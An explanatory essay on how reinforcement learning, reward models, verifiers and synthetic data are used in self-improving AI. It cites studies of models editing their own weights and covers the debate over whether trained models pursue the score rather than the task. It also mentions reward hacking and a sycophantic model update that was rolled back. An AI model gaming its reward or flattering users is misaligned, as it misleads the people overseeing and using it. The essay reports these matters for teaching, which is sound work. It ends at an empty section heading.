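# Reinforcement learning and synthetic data in self-improving AI: what a non-expert can understand and where experts are needed

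## How a language model is trained, and three meanings of self-improvement

AI companies use reinforcement learning and synthetic data to build and improve the models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a task, a person or a program scores each attempt, and training then makes higher-scoring attempts more likely. Synthetic data is training data that an AI model has written, wholly or partly. Both methods can use a model's own output to train it, so they matter to the question of whether an AI system can improve itself.

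People often discuss that question under the loose term "recursive self-improvement". Researchers at METR (2026), an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, noted that some writers apply the term whenever a model's abilities help improve models, while others reserve it for growth that is fully autonomous or faster than exponential. The METR researchers decided not to use it as a technical term. In its stricter sense, it means improvement that also makes a system better at producing the next improvement.

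### Weights, base models and post-training

A language model takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. After "The capital of France is", a decent model gives "Paris" nearly all of the probability. The probabilities depend on the model's weights, which are the numbers inside it that training changes. Kimi K3, a large Chinese model whose weights anyone can download, has 2.8 trillion of them.

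A language model is first trained to predict the next token in a text. A program feeds it an enormous amount of text, compares its probabilities with the token that actually came next, and adjusts the weights slightly to make that token more probable. Repeating this many times produces a base model, which is good at continuing text but not much else. Given a question, a base model may continue with three more questions, since lists of questions are common in text. Post-training is all the training that comes after the base model. It usually includes examples of instructions followed well, and it includes reinforcement learning, in which scores rather than example texts determine how the weights change.

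Once a company releases the model, its weights normally stay the same. A conversation with a chatbot, even one in which the user corrects it, does not change them unless the company later uses that conversation for more training.

### Why the same question gets different answers

To produce an answer, the software running the model picks the next token at random according to the probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats until the answer is complete. This is called sampling, and it is why a model can answer the same question differently each time even though its weights haven't changed.

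Suppose a small model answers "What is 17 × 24?" in three steps: 17 × 20 = 340, then 17 × 4 = 68, then 340 + 68 = 408. If it gives the right number a probability of 90% at each step and never recovers from a mistake, its chance of getting the whole calculation right is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, so about 73 of every 100 answers will be 408. One of the others might be 404, because the model drew 64 instead of 68 at the second step. These figures are invented, and the best current models would hardly ever get such an easy calculation wrong, but on harder problems the effect is real and measurable.

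Zhang and Li (2026), in *Recursive Self-Editing*, had a model with 27 billion weights answer each of a set of mathematics problems four times. The model got 76.3% of the answers right, but for 82.6% of the problems at least one of the four was right. The two percentages would be equal if the model were always right on some problems and always wrong on the rest. The gap implies that the model was right on some tries and wrong on others for between 8% and 25% of the problems. Reinforcement learning depends on this variation because it works by favouring the better attempts at a problem.

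### Benchmarks and held-out tests

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed way of scoring them, which lets people compare models. For example, SWE-bench gives a model the code of a real software project and a real bug report, then checks whether the model's fix passes the project's own tests. *When AI builds itself*, a June 2026 essay by Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, reports that models' scores on SWE-bench rose from the low single digits to nearly 100% in two years. A benchmark is called "saturated" when scores are so close to the maximum that they no longer show which of the good models is better.

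A benchmark score also loses its meaning when the developers have already used the tasks. A model trained on a task may have memorised the answer. Choosing between versions of a model by their scores on a task also makes those scores less reliable. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) analyses a case in which a program scores a starting system and then 99 proposed changes, none of which helps, and accepts any change whose score beats the best so far. Because scores are noisy, the program accepts about four changes on average by luck alone. If the noise has a standard deviation of 2 points, the final version appears to be about 5 points better than the first, but the expected gain on a fresh test is zero.

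The remedy is a held-out test, whose tasks nobody has used for training or for choosing between versions. The two kinds of score can differ a good deal. Zhang and Li had their model propose changes to itself over five rounds, and they used one set of problems to decide which changes to keep. The score on that set rose by 2.5 points. The score on a separate set that had played no part in the process is the more reliable measure, and it rose by about 1.5.

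### A better answer, a better model, a better improver

*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, defines self-improvement as a system helping to produce a better version "of itself or of its own outputs", as judged by some evaluator. This definition covers very different things, so it helps to distinguish a better answer, a better model and a better improver.

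A chatbot can improve an answer by revising its draft, as when it checks its working and changes 404 to 408. This doesn't change the model's weights, so the next person who asks has the same 73% chance of getting the right answer as before. In the survey's phrase, refined outputs "evaporate when the episode ends". Revision doesn't always help, either. The survey cites an influential result that earlier models largely failed to correct their own reasoning without outside feedback and sometimes made a right answer wrong. Revision works much better when something external, such as a failing software test, reveals an error. It also takes extra computation on every question. In one comparison of 34 set-ups that the survey describes, the largest gain was about 7 percentage points and required roughly twenty times the computation.

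Training a model on its own marked solutions improves it. In the best-known method, called STaR, the model writes out solutions to many problems, keeps those that reach the correct final answer, trains on them, and repeats the process. In the multiplication example, this might raise the chance of a correct step from 90% to 97%. The chance of getting the whole problem right would then rise from 73% to about 91%, for every user and with no extra work per question. But the method itself, which people designed, does not change. The trained model is better at arithmetic, but there is no reason yet to think it is better at designing training methods.

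A model can also change its weights without any training in the usual sense. Fan, He and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, gave a model with 27 billion weights access to those weights and to its marked answers to practice problems, and let it run itself. The model wrote changes to the weights directly, and its best edit raised accuracy from 57.2% to 63.8% on 490 problems it had never seen. Before the edit, some of its answers repeated a sentence until they hit the length limit; afterwards, fewer answers hit the limit. A smaller model from the same family submitted an edit that cut its own accuracy from 47.5% to zero. This experiment fits the "better model" meaning of self-improvement, because each editing session started again from the original weights and no improved version made the next edit. Zhang and Li did let each edited model write the next edit,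 but a rising mathematics score does not show that the later versions were better editors.

Some improvements fall between a better answer and a better model. Many AI systems are agents, which are models that work in a loop with tools. The code, instructions and stored notes around the model make up its harness. When an agent saves a useful note for next time, the change lasts even though the model's weights stay the same. Chen, Zhu and Zheng count this as a persistent change, alongside a change of weights. That seems right, but the system has improved rather than the model. Saved material also doesn't always help. On a test of stored "skills", short written procedures that an agent can look up, Chen, Wang and Qu report that procedures written by people raised success rates by 16.2 points, while those written by models gave no measurable gain.

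A better improver is harder to recognise. *Who Improves the Robot?* (2026) proposes that a change must alter the mechanism of improvement itself, such as its objective, its update rule or the way it selects what to keep, and that the system must retain the change for later improvement. An AI system that redesigns a training method to need half as many examples would therefore qualify only if it kept the new method for improving itself later. Running the old mechanism for another round does not qualify, and neither does a speed-up that goes to some other model. Anthropic, for example, tests each new Claude release by asking it to speed up code that trains a small AI model. The average speed-up rose from about 3 times in May 2025 to about 52 times in April 2026, whereas a skilled person would need four to eight hours to reach 4 times. This is strong evidence of skill at a task that matters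 for building AI, but doing the task does not improve the Claude model that does it. Such speed-ups contribute to Claude's improvement only if someone uses them to train the next model.

A change to the mechanism may be retained without being an improvement. *Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026), a review of work on robots, places a revised learning process on one level and a verified gain in the ability to improve on another. Chen, Zhu and Zheng likewise warn that an improver is not necessarily more effective because a system can edit it. Their test gives the earlier and later improvers the same starting system and the same budget, and compares what each produces.

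In *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026) ran a test of this kind on AIDE², a system that rewrites the code of an AI research agent while the weights of the models inside stay fixed. After eight days of automatic rewriting, the agent matched or beat one that engineers had developed over two years, on four held-out benchmarks. During that run, the engineers' agent did the rewriting. When the researchers put a rewritten agent in charge and compared it with the engineers' agent from the same starting point, three runs each, the average final scores were 0.780 and 0.782. They called this result inconclusive, so AIDE² produced a better research agent, but whether that agent is also better at improving agents remains open. AIDE² made its improvements without changing any weights, so a system doesn't have to achieve the three kinds of self-improvement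 in order.

In 2015, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy proposed a stricter classification, which reserves "strong" recursive self-improvement for systems whose underlying ability to improve increases. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (July 2026) applied this classification and found no deployed system that convincingly qualified as "strong".

### What "self" covers

The word "self" suggests a single being with a lasting identity, and some popular writing takes it that way. In the newspaper column *Recursive Self-Improvement*, Potarazu (2026) asks what happens when the thing being improved "takes on its own will". None of the cases above requires a will, but researchers do have to decide what counts as part of the system, and they decide this differently.

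In the narrowest sense of self-improvement, the same weights must both produce the improvement and receive it. *Self-WSP* (Takehi et al., 2026) describes two cases that show the distinction. In the first, another model edited the weights of a very small one, and the small model's accuracy on a mathematics benchmark rose from 7.9% to 48.1%. In the second, the paper's own experiment, the small model edited itself. The best versions reached more than four times the original accuracy, though typical runs made little further progress as the editing continued. Only the second case is self-improvement in this sense, although both involve the same kind of change.

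*Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (Yang, Xerri and colleagues, 2026) uses a much broader definition. It allows teacher models, automatic checkers and other outside components, as long as the process runs without continuous human supervision once it has started. This definition is convenient for engineers, but it stretches the ordinary meaning of "self-improvement", because a model trained on solutions written by an older, stronger model has learned from a teacher.

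Anthropic defines self-improvement differently, as an AI system being able to design and develop its own successor without human help. The successor is a new model with new weights, so the improvement happens across a series of models, and the old model doesn't change. The forum post *What do people mean by “recursive self-improvement”?* makes the same distinction, calling self-improvement "easy" when AI systems replace human researchers and develop other, better AI, and "hard" when an AI modifies itself and keeps its memories and goals.

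At AI companies the boundary has to be wider still, because what improves is an organisation made up of staff, chips, code and several generations of models. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, transcribed a video that Anthropic made for investors in November. In it the company says that moving its software to a new family of chips used to take dozens of engineers months, and that its Mythos model got Claude running on AMD chips in three days with almost no human help. The company also describes "compute multipliers", discoveries that let it train the same model with less computing; a fourfold multiplier cuts 100 units of computing to 25. Neither kind of progress alters the weights of the model that contributed to it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) correctly notes that recursive improvement can run through such an arrangement and need not involve one AI rewriting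 itself. This is less exotic than it sounds, because computer makers have long used their own computers to design the next ones, although the share of the work that models now do is new.

### Who validates each change

An AI system can do work without also being the one that approves it. As of May 2026, Claude had written more than 80% of the code that Anthropic added to its own software, with engineers directing and reviewing. Chen, Wang and Qu sort systems into three groups by who validates an improvement.

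- A person reviews every change. An engineer who reads each piece of AI-written code before accepting it works this way. The arrangement is slow, and Anthropic expects human review to become the bottleneck if people cannot read code as fast as Claude writes it.
- A person audits an automatic signal. In STaR an answer key marks thousands of solutions that nobody reads, and people look at the resulting scores and decide whether to use the model. Nearly all the work in the survey is of this kind.
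- Nobody reviews the change. The system proposes, tests and applies its own improvements.

Real projects do not always fit these meanings neatly. In the eight-day run of AIDE², a program accepted or rejected each rewrite with no person involved, but researchers had chosen the tasks and the scoring beforehand and tested the final agents afterwards. So whether people were checking depends on whether one looks at a single change or the whole run. Anthropic describes a similar division in a safety research project on how well a weak model can supervise a stronger one. Agents running on Claude designed every experiment and closed 97% of the gap between a poor result and the best possible one, while two human researchers closed 23% in about a week. People had still picked the problem and written the scoring rubric, and the method did not transfer cleanly to full-size models. People at OpenAI also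 continue to set priorities, assess results and decide what to develop and release, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (September 2026).

Human involvement matters most when a system can change how it is scored. Chen, Zhu and Zheng treat this as a separate kind of change, because scores from before and after it are not on the same scale. Unless someone outside the system keeps a fixed test, a rising score may only mean that the scoring has become more lenient.

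## Reinforcement learning: how a score changes a model

The text that trains a base model supplies the right next token every time. In reinforcement learning, the training program has only a reward, a number for each of the model's attempts. The most common way to turn rewards into new weights is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which compares several attempts at the same question. *The Five Stages of Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a blog post by someone learning the subject, names GRPO as the usual choice as of June 2026.

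### One training step

At the start of a training step, the model writes several attempts at one question. A program or a judge gives each attempt a reward, which for a maths question with a known answer can be 1 for right and 0 for wrong. The training program then adjusts the model's weights so that attempts with rewards above the group's average become more likely and those below it less likely.

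The comparison gives each attempt a number, its advantage:

advantage = (reward − mean reward in the group) ÷ standard deviation of the rewards in the group

The standard deviation measures how spread out the rewards are. Suppose the model makes eight attempts and two are right. The mean reward is 2 ÷ 8 = 0.25, so the right attempts are 0.75 above it and the wrong ones 0.25 below. Squaring these eight distances, averaging the squares and taking the square root gives a standard deviation of 0.433. Dividing each distance by 0.433 gives an advantage of about +1.73 for each right attempt and about −0.58 for each wrong one.

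To adjust the weights, the program works out which small change to each weight would make a piece of text more probable, as it does in base training. Here the text is the model's own attempt, and the program multiplies the change by the advantage. An advantage of +1.73 makes an attempt more probable, while −0.58 makes it less probable, with a multiplier a third as large. The calculation includes no information about what went wrong in a failed attempt or what a good one would have looked like.

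The push doesn't affect all tokens equally. *Mid-Training with Self-Generated Data Improves Reinforcement Learning in Language Models* (RRV, Dineen and colleagues, 2026) derives how far one update moves the probability of a token. If the model splits its probability evenly between two tokens, the change is proportional to ½ × ½ = 0.25. If it already gives one token 99%, the change is proportional to 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, which is 2,500 times smaller. Reinforcement learning therefore mostly changes choices where the model gave several tokens a real chance, and it barely changes near-certain choices, even when they are wrong.

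### Why the difficulty of the questions matters

The same right answer can have very different effects, depending on how the other attempts in its group turned out.

| Right attempts out of 8 | Mean reward | Standard deviation | Advantage of each right attempt | Advantage of each wrong attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | (none right) | 0 |
| 1 | 0.125 | 0.33 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.43 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
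| 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | 0.875 | 0.33 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 1 | 0 | 0 | (none wrong) |

When all eight attempts succeed or all eight fail, every reward equals the mean. The formula would then divide zero by zero, which the software treats as zero, so the rewards do not change the model. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* that reinforcement learning cannot improve a model that cannot produce even one correct attempt. They therefore tested several base models before any training by generating eight answers to each question and counting how often at least one was right.

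A question also becomes less useful for training as the model gets better at it. The model from the previous section answers "What is 17 × 24?" correctly 73% of the time, so about 8% of its groups of eight answers will be all correct and therefore useless for training. Once it answers correctly 91% of the time, nearly half of its groups will be useless, though they will take as much computing to produce. Questions that are too hard have a similar problem. If the model gets a question right only 1% of the time, all eight answers will be wrong in 92% of groups. Developers therefore need questions that the current model sometimes gets right, and harder ones as it improves.

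Specialists disagree about details of this formula, including whether to divide by the standard deviation. Dividing doubles the effect of a question that the model gets right half the time, but triples the effect of one that it gets right one or seven times out of eight. Liu and colleagues consider this extra weight on very hard and very easy questions a bias, and their version of the method leaves out the division.

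### The penalty for drifting

Many training set-ups also subtract a penalty for drifting from a reference model, usually a frozen copy of the model from the start of training. The penalty grows as the two models' probabilities move apart. In the version that the Chinese company DeepSeek used for *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the penalty is 0 for an answer to which both models give the same probability, about 0.19 for one that has become twice as probable, and about 1.40 for one that has become ten times as probable. DeepSeek multiplied the penalty by a coefficient of 0.001, so even the tenfold change subtracts only 0.0014, which is tiny compared with an advantage of +1.73.

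The penalty is mainly there to keep the reward reliable. As Liu and colleagues explain, developers often use a judge that learned people's preferences from the starting model's answers, and its scores become unreliable once the trained model's answers are very different from those. An answer key doesn't have this weakness, so Liu and colleagues drop the penalty for maths questions, which also saves the memory and computing that the reference model would take up.

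DeepSeek used answer keys but still kept the penalty. It replaced the reference model with the latest version of the model being trained every 400 steps, so the penalty slowed the model's drift without limiting how far it could eventually go.

### The dog and its treat

People often explain reinforcement learning by comparing it to training a dog, which gets a treat when it sits and so sits more often. Much of the comparison holds, because the dog tries things and the ones that earn a treat become more frequent, without anyone explaining what sitting is. The comparison also covers the group in which every attempt fails, since a trainer who waits for a dog to roll over by itself may wait all day with nothing to reward.

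The comparison with a dog treat is misleading about what happens to the reward. A dog eats the treat, remembers it and may sit tomorrow in the hope of another. In the training described here, a language model receives nothing. Its answer is scored after it has finished writing, and a separate program uses the score to calculate new weights. When the model later answers a user, there is usually no score. The treat also has a fixed value, whereas the effect of a right answer in GRPO ranges from +2.65 to zero in the table above.

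In the essay *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), the AI safety researcher Alex Turner proposed replacing the suggestive word "reward" with "cognition-updater", because a reward strengthens whatever computations came before it. His example is a robot whose trainer rewards it by pressing a button each time it puts rubbish in a bin. The training strengthens the computations for recognising rubbish and picking it up. Turner argues that if the robot later works out what the button does, it has no obvious reason to seize it, since thoughts about the button played no part in the behaviour that the training strengthened.

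Turner argued that training a system by selecting for high reward need not make it seek reward, just as evolution selected people for passing on their genes without making that their main goal. By his test, a system seeks reward if it reliably chooses getting the reward without completing the task over completing the task without getting the reward. He did not claim that such systems are impossible, and he expected advanced systems to care about reward to some degree, but not primarily.

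Others disagreed. The writer Gwern argued that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning methods, according to *When is reward ever the optimization target?*, a forum post that sought proofs or experiments to settle the matter. One argument for this view is that a system that understands how its trainers score it can score higher by aiming at the score than by aiming at the task when the two differ. Training would then strengthen its tendency to aim at the score. Unlike Turner's robot, a language model has been trained on a great deal of text about rewards, graders and AI training before its first scored attempt, so thoughts about reward may already be there to strengthen. Turner wrote in the essay that he had not yet analysed this case.

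The mechanism shows that the model doesn't receive a treat and that a reward doesn't automatically become a goal, but it doesn't settle whether a particular trained model pursues high scores. That has to be tested by experiments, which are hard to design because a model that aims at the score and one that aims at the task behave identically whenever the score is accurate. Reward hacking, which a later section covers, doesn't settle the question either, because training can strengthen a trick that scores well whether or not the model has any concept of the score.

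### One score for thousands of tokens

In basic GRPO, every token in an attempt gets the same advantage. If the model multiplies 17 by 24 and correctly writes 17 × 20 = 340, but then writes 17 × 4 = 64 instead of 68, training makes the correct 340 less probable along with the mistake. If an attempt tries three wrong approaches before finding the answer, training makes all three more probable.

Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, complained about this in an October 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He called it "sucking supervision through a straw" because the model may do a minute of work, and the training spreads a single verdict over all of it. He said a person who had solved a problem would go back over the solution and consider which parts had gone well.

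The method works anyway because the errors tend to cancel out over many attempts. In the multiplication example, each of the three steps is right 90% of the time. Attempts that get the first step right end in the correct answer 81% of the time, and attempts that get it wrong never do. The average over all attempts is 73%. A correct first step therefore appears mostly in above-average attempts, so training strengthens it on balance, even though some individual updates weaken it. This requires a very large number of attempts. Karpathy said that reinforcement learning is terrible and that everything before it was much worse, and both judgments seem fair.

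DeepSeek tried to remedy this by scoring each step separately, but it didn't work well enough. *DeepSeek-R1* gives three reasons. It is hard to define what counts as one step in general reasoning, it is hard to tell whether an intermediate step is correct, and using a model to judge the steps invites reward hacking. By June 2026, practice had shifted towards scoring only the final result, according to the blog post *The Five Stages of Reinforcement Learning*. Its author was puzzled that this works at all, and compared it to a school where the teacher sets the curriculum and then just tells the pupils to try harder. The author suspects that such a school might work for a 16-year-old but not for a toddler.

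### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

DeepSeek tested how far reinforcement learning could improve a base model without first training it on worked solutions. It started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, which has 671 billion weights, and called the result DeepSeek-R1-Zero. The model was given a short instruction to write out its reasoning and then its answer. The questions came from mathematics, programming, science and logic, where a program can check the result. The reward had two parts, one for a correct result and one for putting the reasoning between the right markers. No model judged the answers, and the reward did not measure the quality of the reasoning. Chen, Wang and Qu find in their survey that self-training works in fields where results can be checked in this way and degrades elsewhere.

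In each step, the model wrote 16 attempts at each of 32 questions. Over 10,400 steps, it made about 5.3 million attempts. If each verdict is either right or wrong, all the verdicts would fit in less than a megabyte, whereas the base model had learned from 14.8 trillion tokens of text. The run used 512 chips for a little over eight days, which DeepSeek estimates cost about $202,000 at rental prices. That figure doesn't include the far more expensive training of the base model.

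DeepSeek tracked the model's progress on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for strong high-school students. Its average accuracy rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. When the model answered each question 64 times and DeepSeek counted only the most common answer, accuracy reached 86.7%. *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025), written soon after the release, gives 71.0% instead of 77.9%. The best models have long since exceeded all these scores, but the experiment remains one of the clearest public demonstrations of what this kind of training does.

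DeepSeek used AIME as its main guide while developing the method, and the 2024 questions were already public when the base model's training data ended in July 2024, so the AIME result is not a clean held-out test. A Chinese mathematics olympiad held after that date is better evidence. R1-Zero scored 88.1% on it, while DeepSeek-V3, which the company made from the same base model by more conventional post-training, scored 43.2%. The improvement in mathematics was real and large, but it was uneven, as expected from the difficulty argument. On another set of maths problems, scores on the easier levels soon reached 90% to 95% and stayed there, while scores on the hardest level climbed from about 55% to 90%.

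The model's answers also grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands, and words such as "wait", "mistake" and "check" became five to seven times as frequent. "Wait" was almost absent early on and surged after training step 8,000. In one such passage, the model broke off and started again. DeepSeek called this an "aha moment" and said the model had developed the behaviour by itself.

Liu and colleagues gave 500 maths questions to DeepSeek-V3-Base, the model before any reinforcement learning, and found the same behaviour, including the words "aha" and "wait". Training had made it more frequent, but answers in which R1-Zero reconsidered its work were not necessarily more likely to be right. They also argue that answers grew longer partly because GRPO, as commonly written, divides an attempt's effect by its number of tokens. With an advantage of −0.58, a wrong answer of 100 tokens gets a push of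 −0.0058 per token, while a wrong answer of 1,000 tokens with the same advantage gets −0.00058, so training discourages long wrong answers less than short ones. When they removed this division, wrong answers stopped getting steadily longer.

Despite the name "Zero", the base model had other advantages. Its training text included a great deal of mathematics and code, which DeepSeek says exposed it to many examples of written reasoning. Some of the web pages in that text also contained answers written by OpenAI's models, though DeepSeek did not add them on purpose. The model was trained without worked solutions only in the sense that nobody supplied any during the reinforcement learning stage. A later section discusses whether such training creates new abilities or brings out existing ones.

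A strong starting point seems to matter a lot. DeepSeek first tried the method on models with 7 billion and 16 billion weights, but they failed to improve meaningfully on AIME and tended to repeat themselves as their answers grew longer. Size alone can't explain their failure, because DeepSeek later succeeded with a different 7-billion-weight model that specialised in mathematics. It scored 18.1% on the 2025 AIME, whose questions did not exist when that model came out, while a conventionally trained version scored 4.6%. The blog author's school analogy therefore holds up fairly well, since being told only "right" or "wrong" helps a model that already knows enough to be right sometimes.

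### When a run rises and then collapses

A training run can improve for a long time and then collapse, even when the answer key is correct. Accuracy drops, and the answers turn into repetition or nonsense. *DeepSeek-R1* reports no such collapse for R1-Zero, but it credits several staff members with work on keeping training stable, and its remarks on settings show where problems can start.

The model's attempts go out of date as its weights change. To save time, DeepSeek had the model write 8,192 attempts at once, divided them into 16 batches and adjusted the weights after each batch. By the last batch, the model had already changed 15 times since it wrote the attempts. To allow for this, the program compares each attempt's old and new probabilities, and stops pushing the model towards an attempt once the new probability exceeds a chosen multiple of the old one. A traditional limit is 1.2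 times the old probability, but DeepSeek used 11 times for DeepSeek-R1, the model that followed R1-Zero. The company reports that a lower limit can throw away useful corrections and make the model worse, while a higher one may make training unstable.

Another source is the software. The program that writes the attempts is often separate from the one that adjusts the weights, and because of rounding the two can give slightly different probabilities for the same token. If the difference is 0.1% per token and always goes in the same direction, it grows to a factor of 2.7 over 1,000 tokens, and modern models write answers many times longer than that.

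Once a model has got much worse, further training with the reward may not repair it. The damaged model produces the next attempts, and if they all fail, every advantage is zero and checking them against the answer key doesn't indicate how to improve the model. Engineers therefore save copies of the weights during training so they can return to an earlier version.

Anyone can see on a graph that a run has collapsed, but finding the cause takes experience. An engineer would check whether the attempts had lost their variety, whether answers were hitting the length limit, and how far the two programs' probabilities had moved apart, then probably repeat part of the run with one setting changed. A small change to a setting can have a large effect that a general account of reinforcement learning would not lead a reader to expect. When DeepSeek compared GRPO with an older method, the older method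 did considerably worse than GRPO with one setting at its usual value of 0.95, but almost as well with that setting at 1.0.

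## Who gives the score: people, other models and automatic checks

In DeepSeek's experiment, programs checked each answer and scored it. Most requests to a chatbot, such as a request for a condolence letter, have no correct answer to check against. Developers therefore also use scores from people and other models, and often combine these sources when training a single model. Google's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card*, for example, lists both human preference data and theorem-proving data.

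### People and reward models

People find it hard to give consistent marks. One rater's 7 out of 10 is another's 5, and the same rater may become stricter over an afternoon. Choosing the better of two answers is easier, so developers usually show a rater two answers to the same question and record the choice. They then train a reward model to predict these choices. A reward model is usually a language model that its developers have adapted to produce a single number, the score, for any answer. The standard formula turns the difference between two scores into a probability:

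chance that a rater prefers A to B = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

Here e is a constant, about 2.718, and the formula is called the logistic function. Equal scores give 50%, a difference of 1 gives 73%, and a difference of 3 gives 95%. Suppose a reward model early in its training scores A at 0.2 and B at 0.9, which implies a 33% chance that a rater prefers A. If the rater does choose A, the training program adjusts the model to raise A's score and lower B's, in proportion to the 67-point gap between 33% and 100%. After many thousands of comparisons, the reward model can score answers that no person has read. Reinforcement learning that uses those scores as rewards is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

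The difference between two answers' scores reflects how many raters would prefer the higher-scoring answer, not how much better it is. Suppose 95 of 100 raters slightly prefer the warmer of two answers. The best-fitting scores are then about 2.9 apart. If only 60 of 100 raters choose an answer with the right drug dose over one with the wrong dose, because the error is easy to miss, the scores are about 0.4 apart. Training on these scores would push harder for warmth than for the right dose.

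Human judgments are also expensive. In *Lecture 7* of his course on post-training, Nathan Lambert estimates that one human preference costs between $1 and more than $10, while one from an AI model costs less than a cent. Even at $1 per judgment, paying people to judge DeepSeek-R1-Zero's 5.3 million attempts would have cost 26 times as much as the computing.

### Models as judges

A model can make the comparisons instead of people, which is an obvious saving. Lambert repeats a rule of thumb that human judgments have a lot of noise and little bias, while AI judgments have little noise and a lot of bias. Noise mostly cancels out over many comparisons, because a tired rater is about as likely to slip in one direction as in the other. Bias doesn't cancel out, so a judge that tends to pick long answers will still do so in the millionth comparison, and training will produce long answers.

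The rule is only rough, since human raters share biases too. Anthropic researchers found in 2023 that raters sometimes preferred a well-written answer that agreed with the user to a truthful one. AI judges agree with people about 80% of the time, according to a result cited in Chen and colleagues' survey. The same result showed that AI judges can favour an answer because of its position on the page or its length, or because they wrote it. Lambert reports that some studies got the best results by sending hard comparisons to people and the rest to a model, and that leading companies still guard their human preference data as a competitive advantage.

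Anthropic made the earliest documented large-scale use of AI feedback in 2022, with a method called Constitutional AI. People first write a list of principles, which can be as simple as telling the truth or not encouraging violence. In the first stage, the model writes an answer, criticises it against one of the principles and revises it, perhaps several times, and then trains on the final versions. In the second stage, a model reads pairs of answers and picks the one that fits the principles better, and these choices train a reward model just as human choices would. People still supply judgment, but they do so by writing the principles instead of making thousands of separate comparisons.

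Developers can also narrow a judge's task by giving it a rubric, a list of separate items to check. Lambert's example is a request for five obscure artefacts for a museum exhibition on ancient mysteries. The rubric requires exactly five artefacts, each from a different culture and period and each with a short description of its significance. It also has more subjective items, such as clear organisation and language that stimulates curiosity. The judge marks each item, and a weighted total becomes the reward. In some rubrics, common mistakes carry negative weights.

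A program could count the artefacts, but only a person or a model can judge whether the language stimulates curiosity. A rubric therefore falls between an opinion and an automatic check. It also covers only what its writer thought of. A rubric with just the items above would not penalise an answer for inventing all five artefacts.

### Answer keys, test programs and proof checkers

Where a task allows it, developers prefer to use a verifier, an automatic check that does not depend on a model's opinion. Specialists call training with such checks reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

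The simplest verifier compares the final answer with a known one. This takes little computation and the result is hard to dispute, but it doesn't check the steps that led to the answer. If a model calculates 17 × 24 by writing 17 × 20 = 350 and 17 × 4 = 58, both steps are wrong, but they add up to the correct answer, 408, so the model gets the full reward. Training then makes both mistakes more likely. Wrong steps rarely lead to the right answer in long calculations, but they often do in multiple-choice questions, where a random guess among four options is right a quarter of the time.

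For software, the verifier runs the model's program and tests it. For example, a program meant to recognise leap years might be tested on 2023, 2024 and 2025. A program that only checks whether the year is divisible by four would pass all three tests, but it would wrongly count 2100 as a leap year. More tests would catch this mistake, but no finite set of tests catches every possible error.

A proof checker such as Lean requires the model to write its proof in a formal language, and accepts it only if every step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules, so confident wording makes no difference. But the checker can't establish whether the formal statement means what people intended. Someone who wants a proof about every even number, but by mistake writes a statement about some even number, may get a valid proof of something trivial. A person still has to read the statement, though that is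 far less work than reading the proof.

### Ranking the signals

Chen and colleagues arrange the sources of feedback from the most to the least reliable.

| Signal | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Formal verifiers | Proof checkers | Few tasks can be stated formally |
| Results of running something | Software tests, benchmarks | Passing does not guarantee correctness |
| Learned judges | Reward models, AI judges | Limited by the judge's own competence, and open to exploitation |
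| A model's own signals | Its confidence, or how often its answers agree | Cheapest, and easiest to game |

Methods lower in the table are less reliable but work for more tasks, because almost any answer comes with some level of confidence, while very few come with a formal proof. The ranking doesn't list answer keys by name, but they probably belong with software tests, since an answer can match the key by luck, as 408 did. A later section discusses models that mark their own work.

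Across the survey, the systems with the strongest demonstrated self-improvement tended to use signals from the top of the table. Chen and colleagues call this "a qualitative pattern" and "not a measured law". Their caution is justified, because the systems differ in subject as well as in signal. Mathematics and programming have good verifiers, but they also have plenty of written material for a base model to learn from and many problems of graded difficulty. A cleaner test would train the same model on the same tasks with different signals. Still, the pattern makes sense, because a training run repeats its scoring millions of times, which gives even a rare error many chances to earn a reward.

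The ranking also doesn't assess whether the goal is worthwhile. A proof checker would accept valid theorems that no mathematician wants, and the survey warns that a system with an accurate evaluator can keep optimising for a goal that is no longer worth pursuing.

### Whether a chatbot learns from each conversation

Human feedback also comes from ordinary users. If a user corrects the spelling of her name, the chatbot spells it properly from then on because the software feeds the whole conversation, including the correction, back into the model with every new message. Some chatbots also have a memory feature, which saves notes about a user and adds them to that user's later conversations. Neither process changes the model's weights, so the correction doesn't help other users, although many people believe that a chatbot learns from each conversation as it happens.

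User feedback can affect the weights later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how. The company collects users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. In a new round of post-training, the model writes new answers to a set of prompts, and a reward signal based on the ratings helps score them, along with signals for correctness, safety and other qualities. Staff then evaluate the new version and test it with a small number of users before releasing it to everyone. OpenAI released five major updates of this kind to its GPT-4o model in about a year. A single thumbs-down, pooled with a vast number of other ratings, might therefore have a tiny influence on a version released weeks or months later, or none if the company doesn't use it.

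One of those updates went badly, and OpenAI went back to the previous version. It could do this because each version is a fixed set of weights that the company can store. If the model had been learning from every conversation, OpenAI would have had no clean earlier version to restore.

Researchers are working on models that adjust their weights during use, a technique called test-time training. Chen and colleagues describe the resulting changes as lasting for a session. A company could build a chatbot this way, but the belief about live learning is wrong because companies don't normally do so.

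### Reward hacking

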